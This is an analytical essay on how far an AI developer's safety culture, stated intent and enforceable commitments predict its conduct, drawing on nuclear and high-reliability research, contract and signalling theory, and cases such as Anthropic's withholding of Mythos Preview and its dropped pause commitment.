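# Does an AI Developer's Safety Culture Predict How It Will Act? Stated Intent and Enforceable Commitments as Evidence

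## What safety culture, stated intent and enforceable commitments are

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies publish plans for limiting severe risks from their models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Regulators, investors, customers and the public have to decide early how far to rely on such a plan. It matters most when a model turns out to be more dangerous than its safeguards can handle and a launch date is near, and by then it is too late for outsiders to judge the plan.

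Checking the plan directly is hard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rest on public information, which rarely reveals exactly how a company ran its tests or whether it softened or withheld bad results. Outsiders therefore rely on three kinds of indirect evidence. Stated intent is what a developer says it values or plans to do, with no penalty if it does otherwise. Safety culture is the shared assumptions and habits that decide how much weight an organisation gives to safety in practice. An enforceable commitment is a promise that someone other than the developer's management can check and can enforce, either by penalising a breach or by compelling the developer to comply.

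### Safety culture and safety climate

The phrase "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The phrase spread before people agreed on its meaning, and the panel defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually known as INSAG-4. The definition is the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues get, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". It covers both the framework that management sets up, including lines of responsibility, budgets and audits, and the way staff respond to that framework, so following good procedures mechanically is not enough.

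The panel knew that nobody can observe a questioning attitude directly, and it expected every operator to read the definition and reply, "But this is what we do already". It therefore proposed looking for tangible evidence, such as whether staff follow the procedure when a quicker method is available, whether bonuses depend on output alone, and how long safety systems have been out of service. In one of its examples, which resembles the problem with AI developers, a plant is idle for safety reasons, staff worry about the delay, and the manager has a chance to show them that safety comes before production. An idle reactor loses money every day, so the manager's response is some evidence of his or her priorities.

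INSAG-4 also puts legislation at the top of its scheme, as the level at which a country lays the basis for safety culture. The report, which made the term popular, does not present culture as a substitute for regulation. This is easy to overlook when people apply the term to industries with fewer inspectors.

*Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare* counts more than 51 definitions that researchers have since proposed, and some researchers complain that the concept has "the definitional precision of a cloud". Most of what they measure is the narrower concept of safety climate, which is what staff say in surveys at a given time about the priority their organisation gives to safety. The idea goes back to Zohar, who wanted to move the argument from blaming workers to what managers do, according to *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*. Many writers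 use "culture" and "climate" interchangeably, which is a mistake when the aim is prediction. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, a paper on a hospital survey, explains that questionnaires give a snapshot of perceptions and generally cannot measure behaviour, values or competence. If nine in ten employees of an AI company said in a survey that their leaders take safety seriously, the survey would measure the climate on one day, as reported by people who may never have watched those leaders choose between safety and a launch.

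### Why declared values can differ from what drives decisions

*Organizational Culture and Leadership* (Schein, 2010) explains how an organisation's conduct can differ from what it says without anybody lying. It divides culture into three levels. The first is artifacts, which are everything a visitor can see or hear, including the offices, the organisation chart, the published list of values, the climate and how people behave. Artifacts are easy to observe but hard to interpret. For example, the Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but Egyptian pyramids were tombs, while Mayan pyramids were both tombs and temples. The second level is espoused beliefs and values, the reasons members give for what they do. The deepest level is basic assumptions, which members take so much for granted that acting on any other premise seems inconceivable.

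An organisation's espoused values may match its underlying assumptions, or they may be rationalisations or hopes. Schein's example is Hewlett-Packard, which promoted consensus and teamwork, but engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

In Schein's account, an assumption forms when a leader proposes something, the group tries it, and it works so many times that people forget it was ever a proposal. An AI company founders' written promise to stop if their safeguards are not ready would therefore start as a leader's belief, and would become an assumption only after the company had stopped several times and done well anyway. Shipping on schedule, meanwhile, is tried again with every product, and the market usually rewards it. This is an inference from the theory, not a finding about any particular developer, but it gives a reason to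 expect the stated value and the working assumption to differ over time, even among sincere people.

Schein holds that one must know a group's assumptions "to predict future behavior correctly", and that learning them takes a long stay inside the group or long conversations with its members. Outsiders judging an AI developer can seldom do either, so they mostly see artifacts.

### What a safety framework contains

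Much of what a developer states about severe risks is in its safety framework, a published policy on how it will assess and limit them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The core is a set of if-then rules. The developer names a capability threshold, such as the ability to significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It then tests its models for that capability, trying to draw out the most they can do. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards against misuse by customers and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenAI applied rules of this kind in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the "Critical" level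 for cybersecurity. This meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, which required stronger safeguards.

A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. Of the twelve frameworks in late 2025, nine set conditions for halting a release, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve had terms for updating the framework itself.

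Some pause commitments include an escape clause, which lets a developer relax the commitment under named conditions, such as a rival moving ahead without safeguards. Williams and Freund trace the history of one such clause in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic at first reserved it for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version of its framework, Anthropic widened the clause to cover a rival on track to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the pause commitment as binding.

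### How binding a promise is

Promises about safety differ in what happens when the developer breaks them. From least to most enforceable, they are value statements, published policies, outside checks, contracts or charters, and legal duties.

A developer faces no penalty for breaking a value statement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". Safety cases are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. The statement gives outsiders useful evidence of what OpenAI regards as good practice, but it sets no requirement that the company could breach.

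A published policy is easier to check, because outsiders can compare it with what the company does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out reports, safeguards and reporting channels in detail. Anthropic also describes it as voluntary, and the board can change it on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. Five versions took effect between February and July 2026. In the February rewrite Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, while one of the two April revisions gave the trustees more say over outside reviews. Revisions can therefore weaken a policy or strengthen it, and a policy that nobody could revise would soon be useless. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI called its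 original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company is updating its policy or retreating from it.

An outside check makes a broken promise harder to hide. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined part of a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an Anthropic early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR could publish that disagreement but could not make Anthropic act on it.

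Contracts and charters give somebody a right. Developers that show confidential material to evaluators typically do so under individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms. METR disclosed some of its terms with Anthropic, which let Anthropic redact non-public information but gave METR the right to reveal that it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Such a term protects disclosure, which is much less than ensuring caution, but the developer cannot remove it by editing its own policy. A charter term binds the company's directors in a similar way, since changing a charter normally takes a shareholder vote. By contrast, the trustees' power to approve Anthropic's outside reviewers was granted in the company's policy, so the board could withdraw it in the next revision.

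The last category is legal duty. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so a developer that breaches its own framework also breaks the law. The developer still writes the framework, however. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document for legal purposes, and OpenAI (2026) explains that its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The more ambitious promises may therefore stay in documents that the company can rewrite.

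Only contracts, charter terms and legal duties can be enforceable commitments. A policy is still stated intent if an outsider reviews it but cannot penalise the developer or compel it to comply.

### Which behaviour the evidence should predict

"Acting safely" is too vague to predict, but five kinds of behaviour are specific enough to use instead. Each can take up the developer's time, cost it money or embarrass it.

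A costly signal is an act that shows intent because a developer without that intent would find it too expensive, and the plainest example is delay. In August 2026 OpenAI had its largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) on hold, and eWeek reported that the company had not said when the run would resume. A long hold can be a costly signal, but a company may also stop because of a security problem it would have had to fix anyway.

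It is easier to verify that a developer has completed the tests it promised. Anthropic aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. The method was meant to match all the participants in its public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. According to its own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic finished on 6 October 2026.

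In its published rules, Anthropic promises to notify its board if an employee reports a breach of its policy and the company finds the report substantiated and the safety risk material. It says only that it "may" notify the public.

It can be hard to tell whether a developer accepts an outside finding. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company reached this conclusion from its general pace of improvement and its forecasts for later models, and not from anything its existing models had done. An earlier version of the filing had also warned that the company might "imminently" meet the threshold. In the declaration, Anthropic moved closer to METR's position but did not concede METR's point, which concerned models that already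 existed in July.

A promise is hardest to keep when rivals are not doing the same. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment partly for this reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

### Predictive validity and the problem of calm periods

Predictive validity is how well a measure taken now forecasts later behaviour or accidents. To test it, a researcher could score developers today on their culture or the strength of their commitments, then count which of them later delayed a release or reported an incident when they had reason to. The measure has some predictive validity only if the high scorers did so more often, however sensible its questions looked. Nobody can run this study properly on AI developers, because there are only about a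 dozen companies and few occasions that really test them, so evidence from older industries matters.

Commercial pressure is the revenue, funding or competitive position a developer would lose by being more careful. In periods when that pressure is low, careful and careless developers have similar reasons to behave well, so their good behaviour does little to tell them apart.

A single decision to put safety ahead of commercial advantage can be stronger evidence that a developer is careful than years of routine good conduct. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a calm period a careful developer publishes its test results 95% of the time and a careless one 90% of the time. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a developer is careful, and then sees it publish its results, should become about 51% confident. Now suppose that when a rival is about to launch, the careful developer delays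 a risky release 60% of the time and the careless one 10% of the time. An observer who starts at 50% and sees a delay should become about 86% confident.

Pressure may also change the organisation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX, which later suffered fatal accidents. A survey taken before that pressure would not have shown the change.

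People who accept all this still disagree about what to rely on. Some trust culture. *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* argues that most safety measures "turn into box-ticking" where people do not care about safety. Others trust only what someone can enforce. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi reports that some critics now regard developers' voluntary commitments as worthless. A third group expects competition to override both culture and commitments in any single company, because a developer that pauses alone may let those with the weakest protections set the pace, as Anthropic itself argues.

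## The case for judging a developer by its culture and intent

One reason to judge an AI developer by its culture is that written rules cannot cover hazards that nobody has foreseen. When such a hazard appears, management usually has to decide what to do without a rule, and its decision depends on the principles and habits it already has.

### Incomplete rules and unforeseen cases

Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes real contracts as "poorly worded, ambiguous" and full of gaps. The key question is then who has the right to decide about the missing parts, which Hart calls the residual control right. In one of his examples, government contracts with private prison companies cover food, hygiene, health care and much else, but are far less complete on guards' use of force and the quality of staff. A company can therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards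 without breaking its contract, and Hart cites evidence that private prisons are more violent.

A safety framework has gaps, as a contract does, and the developer that wrote it has the right to fill them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2018) points out that culture and law both supply implied terms for incomplete contracts between people. No court supplies them for a voluntary policy, so how its gaps are filled depends more on the developer's own culture.

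The economist David Kreps proposed a theory of how culture can guide a firm in situations nobody foresaw. In *Corporate culture and economic theory*, Kreps (1990) argued that economists needed "a framework for dealing with the unforeseen", and Itoh (2016) summarises his theory in *A Retrospective*. An employer and its employees cannot list every task and emergency in advance, so they leave most decisions to the employer. The employees accept this if they trust the employer to be fair, and the employer acts fairly to protect a valuable reputation. But a reputation is hard to keep or lose in an unforeseen case if people disagree about what fairness required. Kreps's solution is a principle that everyone in the firm knows and applies to new cases. He interprets corporate culture as that principle together with the means of communicating it, so that managers can apply it faithfully and their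 staff can check that they do. An AI developer's principle might be never to release a model whose dangers it cannot contain, which would cover hazards for which it had set no threshold.

Itoh notes that the firm has to be long-lived for this to work. Economists commonly write the condition for keeping to a principle as g ≤ dv/(1 − d), where g is the one-off gain from breaking it, v is what the good reputation earns each year, and d is the value the company puts on next year's earnings relative to this year's. At d = 0.9, the company will resist a temptation worth up to nine years of its reputation's earnings, but at d = 0.5, only one year's worth. If a developer's leaders think the next two years will decide who wins in AI, their d is low, and concern for reputation will restrain them less.

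Frydlinger and Hart (2023), in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, similarly doubt that reputation can be relied on, especially after a major shock. They suggest writing principles such as loyalty and equity into a formal contract. In their running example, hospital doctors under contract to a health authority face an unexpected rise in workload. If both sides are purely self-interested, the authority offers no relief and the doctors feel entitled to full relief. Written principles lead each side to give some weight to the other's losses. Suppose that weight is 40%, the authority loses exactly as much from giving relief as the doctors gain, and the model's remaining parameter, which sets how readily each side trades its own losses against the other's, is at the middle of its range. Under the model's formulas, the authority then offers about 31% of full relief, while the doctors think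 69% is fair. The two sides still disagree, but by much less. The doctors can also retaliate by putting less effort into their work, whereas the public has no comparable way to put pressure on an AI developer.

### A hazard outside the written thresholds

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It had assessed the model under its Responsible Scaling Policy for risks from chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model itself and the automation of research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. Its tests also showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic said the policy did not require it to withhold the model, but the company decided against general release and gave access to a few partners for cyber defence.

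This is close to what Kreps's theory predicts for a careful company. The practice also lasted. Anthropic released later models of this class in two forms, one for general use with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and one for vetted users with looser safeguards. A decision about an unforeseen case had become routine, which is how Kreps expected culture to develop.

A sceptic can reply that Anthropic should have written a threshold for cyberattacks, as OpenAI did. In the discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a reader contrasts two interpretations, one that the policy failed to control the release and the other that the danger was of a kind the policy didn't cover. On both interpretations, the model stayed off general sale because management chose to keep it off.

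It is less clear how much that choice shows about intent. Anthropic gave up sales, but a wave of attacks using its model would have hurt the company too. Anthropic also used its discretion to apply one threshold less strictly than it was written. The threshold covers models that can significantly help moderately resourced teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic concedes that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already do this, because they make such teams more productive in general. It decided that this was not the risk it had meant and said it would probably revise the wording. That may well be sensible, but outsiders have to take the company's word for what it meant.

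*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses the company of failing to meet a publication requirement in its own policy. If that is right, anyone judging Anthropic by its culture would have to explain why it did more than its rules required on the big decision but less on a smaller one.

### Decisions that no regulator watches

Even a complete rule depends on people inside the company to apply it honestly, because they choose the tests and decide whether an odd result deserves another week of work. Before Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview widely, it held a 24-hour internal review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage its own systems. Outsiders know about the review only because Anthropic reported it. Anthropic also reports that the model had become too capable for many of its most objective tests to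 be useful, so it relied more on noisy trends and on what its staff said about the model's strengths and weaknesses. An assessment that relies more on such judgement is harder for an auditor to check afterwards.

Banks have the same problem. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department at Silicon Valley Bank ran an internal stress test and found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The bank had a culture of rejecting information that threatened its growth, and the department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors started the run that destroyed it.

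David Manheim argues in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* that companies that do not care about safety avoid regulation or make it useless, citing fraudulent firms that went through audits and carmakers that cheated on emissions tests. Where people do care, audits and standards help them do better. An outsider should therefore find out whether a company cares before relying on its audit results. Manheim says that auditing a careless company is useful only for making its carelessness common knowledge.

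Manheim is not optimistic about AI, however. Airlines and hospitals understand that everything stops when there is a safety problem, and in his view AI companies do not. Checklists and drills maintain a safety culture by dealing with present hazards, while many AI risks lie in the future and fall on other people. The field also took its norms partly from academic research, where few people consider the risks of their own work, and partly from start-ups that value speed. If he is right, the AI industry is badly placed to develop a safety culture, even though that is where it matters most.

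One objection is that outsiders cannot see a developer's culture and companies can imitate a good one. A developer could, for example, appoint an official internal critic and then ignore them. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not genuine, but an outsider would see only the job title. Defenders of the position can point to costly signals, such as a delayed launch, and to the staff, who see much more than outsiders do. Kroll and colleagues note that leading AI experts can choose their employer, and that some move because of how seriously they think a company takes safety. A developer that only pretends to take safety seriously therefore risks losing people it needs.

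### High-reliability organisations

The best-known evidence that habits can keep dangerous work safe comes from research on high-reliability organisations, which do hazardous work for long periods with very few serious failures. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1998) note in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that other researchers had generally expected most organisations doing such work under severe time pressure to fail spectacularly at some point. Their own group set out to study organisations that had not failed in this way.

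In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that the work began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley. She, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, soon joined by Karl Weick, studied the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric's (PG&E) Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. They started with a one-day workshop aboard a carrier with members of all three organisations. They then did intensive case studies, because they thought formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value until researchers knew the basics of what was going on.

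These organisations made routine decisions through the normal hierarchy, but in an emergency, or when the pace rose, whoever had the most expertise decided, whatever their rank. Managers monitored the people doing the work and intervened only when they saw something about to go wrong. On the carriers, a second crew member watched what the first was doing, and crews had twenty different communication devices, so a warning could get through in several ways. Kroll and colleagues add from later research that such organisations treat near misses, which others would dismiss as noise, as information about the state of the system. Weick, in *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability*, drew on air traffic control and NASA to recommend better communication, more delegation and praise for reliability.

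The carriers are also some evidence against the objection that a culture lasts only as long as its leaders. Rochlin and colleagues found that a carrier replaced half its officers every year and had to rebuild its working environment from scratch about every eighteen months, yet performed very well. *Corporate Culture as a Theory of the Firm* offers a model of why cultures are hard to change, which may also explain why some mergers fail. But a carrier's new officers come from the same navy and have similar training, whereas an AI company's new owner may want something quite different. In Kreps's theory, successive managers keep to the firm's principle because each has a stake in its reputation, and an owner who plans to sell soon may have less of a stake.

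The group's choice of cases limits what its research can prove. The group looked for organisations that could easily have failed but had not, and Roberts acknowledges that most research in the field still "selects on the dependent variable". Without studying similar organisations that did have disasters, nobody can tell whether those had the same habits. The group also studied parts of larger organisations, such as PG&E's nuclear plant. Roberts lists the explosion of a PG&E gas pipeline at San Bruno, California, among later failures, so the plant's record was a poor guide to the rest of the company. Similarly, a careful research team at an AI developer may reveal little about the people who set launch dates.

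Strong outside demands also forced the three organisations to be careful. One of Rochlin's criteria for the label is that an organisation must stay reliable or safe to be allowed to keep operating. The organisations developed their habits under these demands, and the studies cannot show that the habits would survive without that pressure. Roberts finds it disconcerting that the label has since become a marketing term.

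### Whether culture is enough

In a July 2026 paper, Kroll and colleagues looked mainly at disasters. They agree with Manheim that audits and documents achieve little in an organisation that does not use them seriously. They also warn against treating culture as something a company can install like an operating system, a comparison taken from Silbey's *Taming Prometheus* (2009). In their account, culture affects which safety actions people regard as possible and legitimate, but people still have to take those actions. For example, culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the junior pilot's decision will stand only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

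Before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal launch in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly that the cold raised the risk of failure. They could speak up, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. Kroll and colleagues conclude that an organisation has to agree in advance that a certain kind of concern will be decisive, so that nobody can reopen the argument each time.

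Kroll and colleagues' example of success is site reliability engineering, the discipline that large technology companies use to keep their services running. The company decides in advance how much failure it will tolerate, and when a service exceeds that amount, engineers can delay new features despite the cost. Executives can often override them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a review afterwards. Outages and lost data damage the company's own business, so it has a reason to accept these limits. When safety conflicts with both a company's short-term and long-term interests, Kroll and colleagues think the limits have to come from outside, for example through regulation.

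On balance, this limits the position more than it supports it. Rules depend on people who are willing to use them, but those people also need a decision that binds their superiors. Whether a safety concern has ever stopped a launch is therefore more useful to know than whether employees feel free to raise one. An AI developer has some reason to bind itself, since a misused model would damage its reputation, but other people would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe. Anthropic has already dropped its pause commitment, partly because of what its rivals were doing.

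Silbey similarly argues that the way people study and talk about safety culture obscures conflicts of interest and differences in power, and often focuses on the attitudes of the workers with the least authority. At an AI company, the employees most worried about a release may have no say in it.

The two bodies of research have opposite weaknesses, because the Berkeley group chose successes to study and Kroll and colleagues drew mostly on disasters. Neither compared similar organisations that had different cultures and faced the same pressure.

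### What the position predicts

If culture drives conduct, developers with stronger safety cultures should give up more revenue or time for safety when no rule requires it. To test this, an observer could rate each developer's culture, then compare how much each gave up in later cases that the written rules did not settle. The rating has to come first, because otherwise a decision like the one on Mythos Preview would count as both evidence of a good culture and a result of it.

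Ambiguous wording in a developer's commitments offers a second test, because a developer with a strong safety culture should more often interpret it against its own commercial interest. Evidence that developers with weak cultures hold back dangerous models just as often would count against judging developers by their culture, since fear of lawsuits or bad publicity would then more likely explain the restraint. So would evidence that developers are cautious only when they are well ahead of their rivals, whatever their staff believe.

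## The case for judging a developer by what can be enforced

An outsider can accept that culture shapes what happens inside a company and still not rely on it, because a careless developer can imitate a good culture. People who trust only enforceable commitments therefore ask what a developer would lose by acting carelessly. If it would lose very little, they expect it to act carelessly as soon as caution becomes expensive.

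### Cheap talk, time inconsistency and decoupling

Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that require no sacrifice to send and that nobody can hold the sender to. "We put safety first" is an example. A careful developer says it because it is true, but a careless one also has reason to say it, since customers, recruits and regulators want to hear it. If both are certain to say it, hearing it doesn't help an outsider tell which kind of developer is speaking.

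In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed the same eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%. Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored 13%. Because the commitments were identical, an outsider could not have used their text to predict which companies would act on them. The researchers counted only public documents, so some of the gap may come from companies that acted without publishing evidence of it. They also warn that a pledge can make a company that has changed nothing appear to have taken significant action.

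Some talk is still informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk is never credible and the view that it generally leads to efficient outcomes. One can test a statement by asking whether the speaker would want listeners to believe it if it were false. A developer has little reason to invent a failed safety test, so an admission of one is more credible than an assurance that all is well. Even admissions need some care, because announcing that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it.

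People can break promises they made sincerely. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the person who made it would choose differently when the time comes to carry it out. Before an AI company has any products, its founders may promise to hold back dangerous models, and they give up nothing by promising. Years later, keeping that promise may lose them customers, investors and their lead over a rival.

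In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe two difficulties that also apply to companies. Incentives that look strong today may look trivial once AI has raised the stakes, and intentions change, either because new people take over or because the same people come to want something else. The comparison is loose, since a dominant state might escape everyone's control while a company remains subject to its government's laws. But companies also replace their leaders, and a new chief executive may care little about a predecessor's promise.

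Writing the promise into a policy helps only if the policy affects daily work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organisations adopt formal structures because society expects them. These structures bring legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, even if they do little for the work. To protect that legitimacy, organisations reduce internal coordination and control, which separates the formal structure from what people do, a separation Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. An AI company could likewise create a safety committee because investors and governments expect one, then let product managers set release dates without consulting it.

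Formal structures can also work against each other. In early 2024 OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors to report concerns. That May, it emerged that under the company's exit papers, departing employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised it (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that the term should not have been in any document. Still, an outsider who knew only about the hotline would have overestimated how freely people could speak about OpenAI.

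### When a promise is worth keeping

A developer that cares only about money has reason to keep a promise when

qF + R ≥ G

Here G is the gain from breaking the promise, F is the penalty, q is the chance that the developer will have to pay it, and R is the loss of reputation, expressed in money. Kreps's theory of corporate culture relies on R alone, and the expression dv/(1 − d) was a way to calculate R.

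Suppose, for illustration, that a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion has promised not to release a model until its safeguards are ready. The safeguards need two more weeks, and waiting would cost the developer 5% of its revenue over that time. Two weeks' revenue is about $1.92 billion, so G is about $96 million. Suppose also that the law caps the fine at $1 million. Even if the developer is certain to pay it, R has to be at least about $95 million for the promise to hold.

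That is only about 0.2% of a year's revenue, however, so a developer that expects to lose one customer in 500 for a year has enough reason to wait. The fine hardly matters in this example and reputation may be enough, which counts against the view that only legal penalties matter.

The promise would have been easier to keep when the company was small. At $1 billion a year in revenue, the same delay would have cost less than $2 million, and the $1 million fine would have covered about half of that. R may grow with the company, but a capped fine does not. G can also be far above $96 million. It would be $5 billion if the safeguards took six months and waiting cost the company 20% of its revenue during that time. Lost revenue overstates G if customers buy later, and understates it if a rival's launch draws them away permanently.

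R depends on what other developers do. Suppose a developer would lose $200 million if it broke its promise while its rivals kept theirs, because cautious business customers would move to a competitor. It then has good reason to wait. If the rivals have already broken similar promises, those customers have nowhere better to go, and R might fall to $40 million. The developer now gains by breaking its promise. To stop it, the fine would have to be at least $56 million if payment were certain, or $112 million if the chance of having to pay were one in two.

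According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, others face market incentives to follow. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Zvi summed up one reaction as "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" People who think this way are unlikely to punish the next company that drops a commitment.

Culture also affects the condition. Managers who would hate to cause a disaster gain less from breaking the promise than the revenue it would bring, so their G is lower. Judging by enforcement is practical because an outsider who cannot measure that dislike can still estimate the fine and the revenue. If money and reputation explain most conduct, developers should keep promises that cost them little money and abandon the expensive ones, whatever their staff believe. Anthropic's record only partly fits this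 prediction. The company finished a promised method for testing its safeguards ahead of schedule and gave up its pause commitment, as predicted, but it also withheld Mythos Preview when its policy did not require it to.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Outsiders seldom know a developer's G or R, but they can see what it is willing to give up. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applied this idea to AI. The paper, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), took four kinds of costly signal from research on international relations, where governments have long had to persuade rivals that they mean what they say.

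In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, the political scientist Kai Quek (2020) derived the scheme from two questions: whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what happens afterwards. Earlier work had covered only two of the four combinations, tying hands and sunk costs.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Examples for AI |
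|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities; licensing and registration requirements |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems; tools that account for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can recover some of the cost by keeping its word | Investments in models whose workings are easier to interpret |

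A reducible cost is one that the signaler partly recovers by following through. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters to show that it is ready to fight. The shelters cost money at once, but they reduce the government's losses if it does go to war. A developer that pays to make its models interpretable presumably recovers some of the money in a similar way, because later inspections are cheaper, but only if it carries them out.

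A signal helps predict a developer's conduct mainly if it changes what the developer will want to do later. A public commitment does this because breaking it damages the developer's reputation, whereas the money spent on a testing centre is gone whether or not anyone acts on the results. Patell and Guest's stronger objection to treating sunk costs as a sign of restraint is that an actor planning to break its word may have more to gain from being trusted than an honest one does, and so will be just as willing to spend the money. A developer that wants to avoid regulation could likewise build an impressive testing centre to gain trust.

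Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising and suggest escrow, in which a third party holds assets that the sender forfeits if it breaks its commitment. In the example above, a $96 million deposit would make the two-week delay worthwhile even for a developer with no reputation to lose, provided it was certain to forfeit the money otherwise. The parties would still have to agree on who decides whether the safeguards were ready.

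One weakness of instalment costs is that the sender may stop bearing them. Quek notes that a promise to bear future costs may therefore need a second commitment to back it, such as a penalty for stopping.

Quek also tested how people respond to each kind of signal. All four made the sender more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. The experiments measured what observers believed, though, and observers can believe a signal that a careless developer could easily copy.

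### The Claude delay and the dispute at OpenAI

*Decoding Intentions* compared signals from two AI developers. OpenAI published a "system card" with its GPT-4 model in March 2023, describing the model's risks and the tests the company had run. *Decoding Intentions* argued that researchers valued the card but that it did less to show OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Competitors had hurried to catch up, and Google had created a fast track through its internal reviews. Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes the paper's view that this showed a willingness to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to provoke. *Decoding Intentions*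 classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar account in February 2026. NDTV reports him as saying that the company had an early Claude before ChatGPT came out, held it back to avoid starting an arms race, and lost the market lead as a result. Amodei has an interest in telling the story this way, and nobody can know what an earlier launch would have earned. Anthropic was also free to end the delay at any time, and it launched Claude after a rival had launched. The delay is therefore evidence that Anthropic would not go first, which is a weaker claim than saying it would wait while others went ahead. Its later retreat from its pause commitment fits the weaker claim. Its decision on Mythos Preview does too, if no rival had a comparable model on sale at the time.

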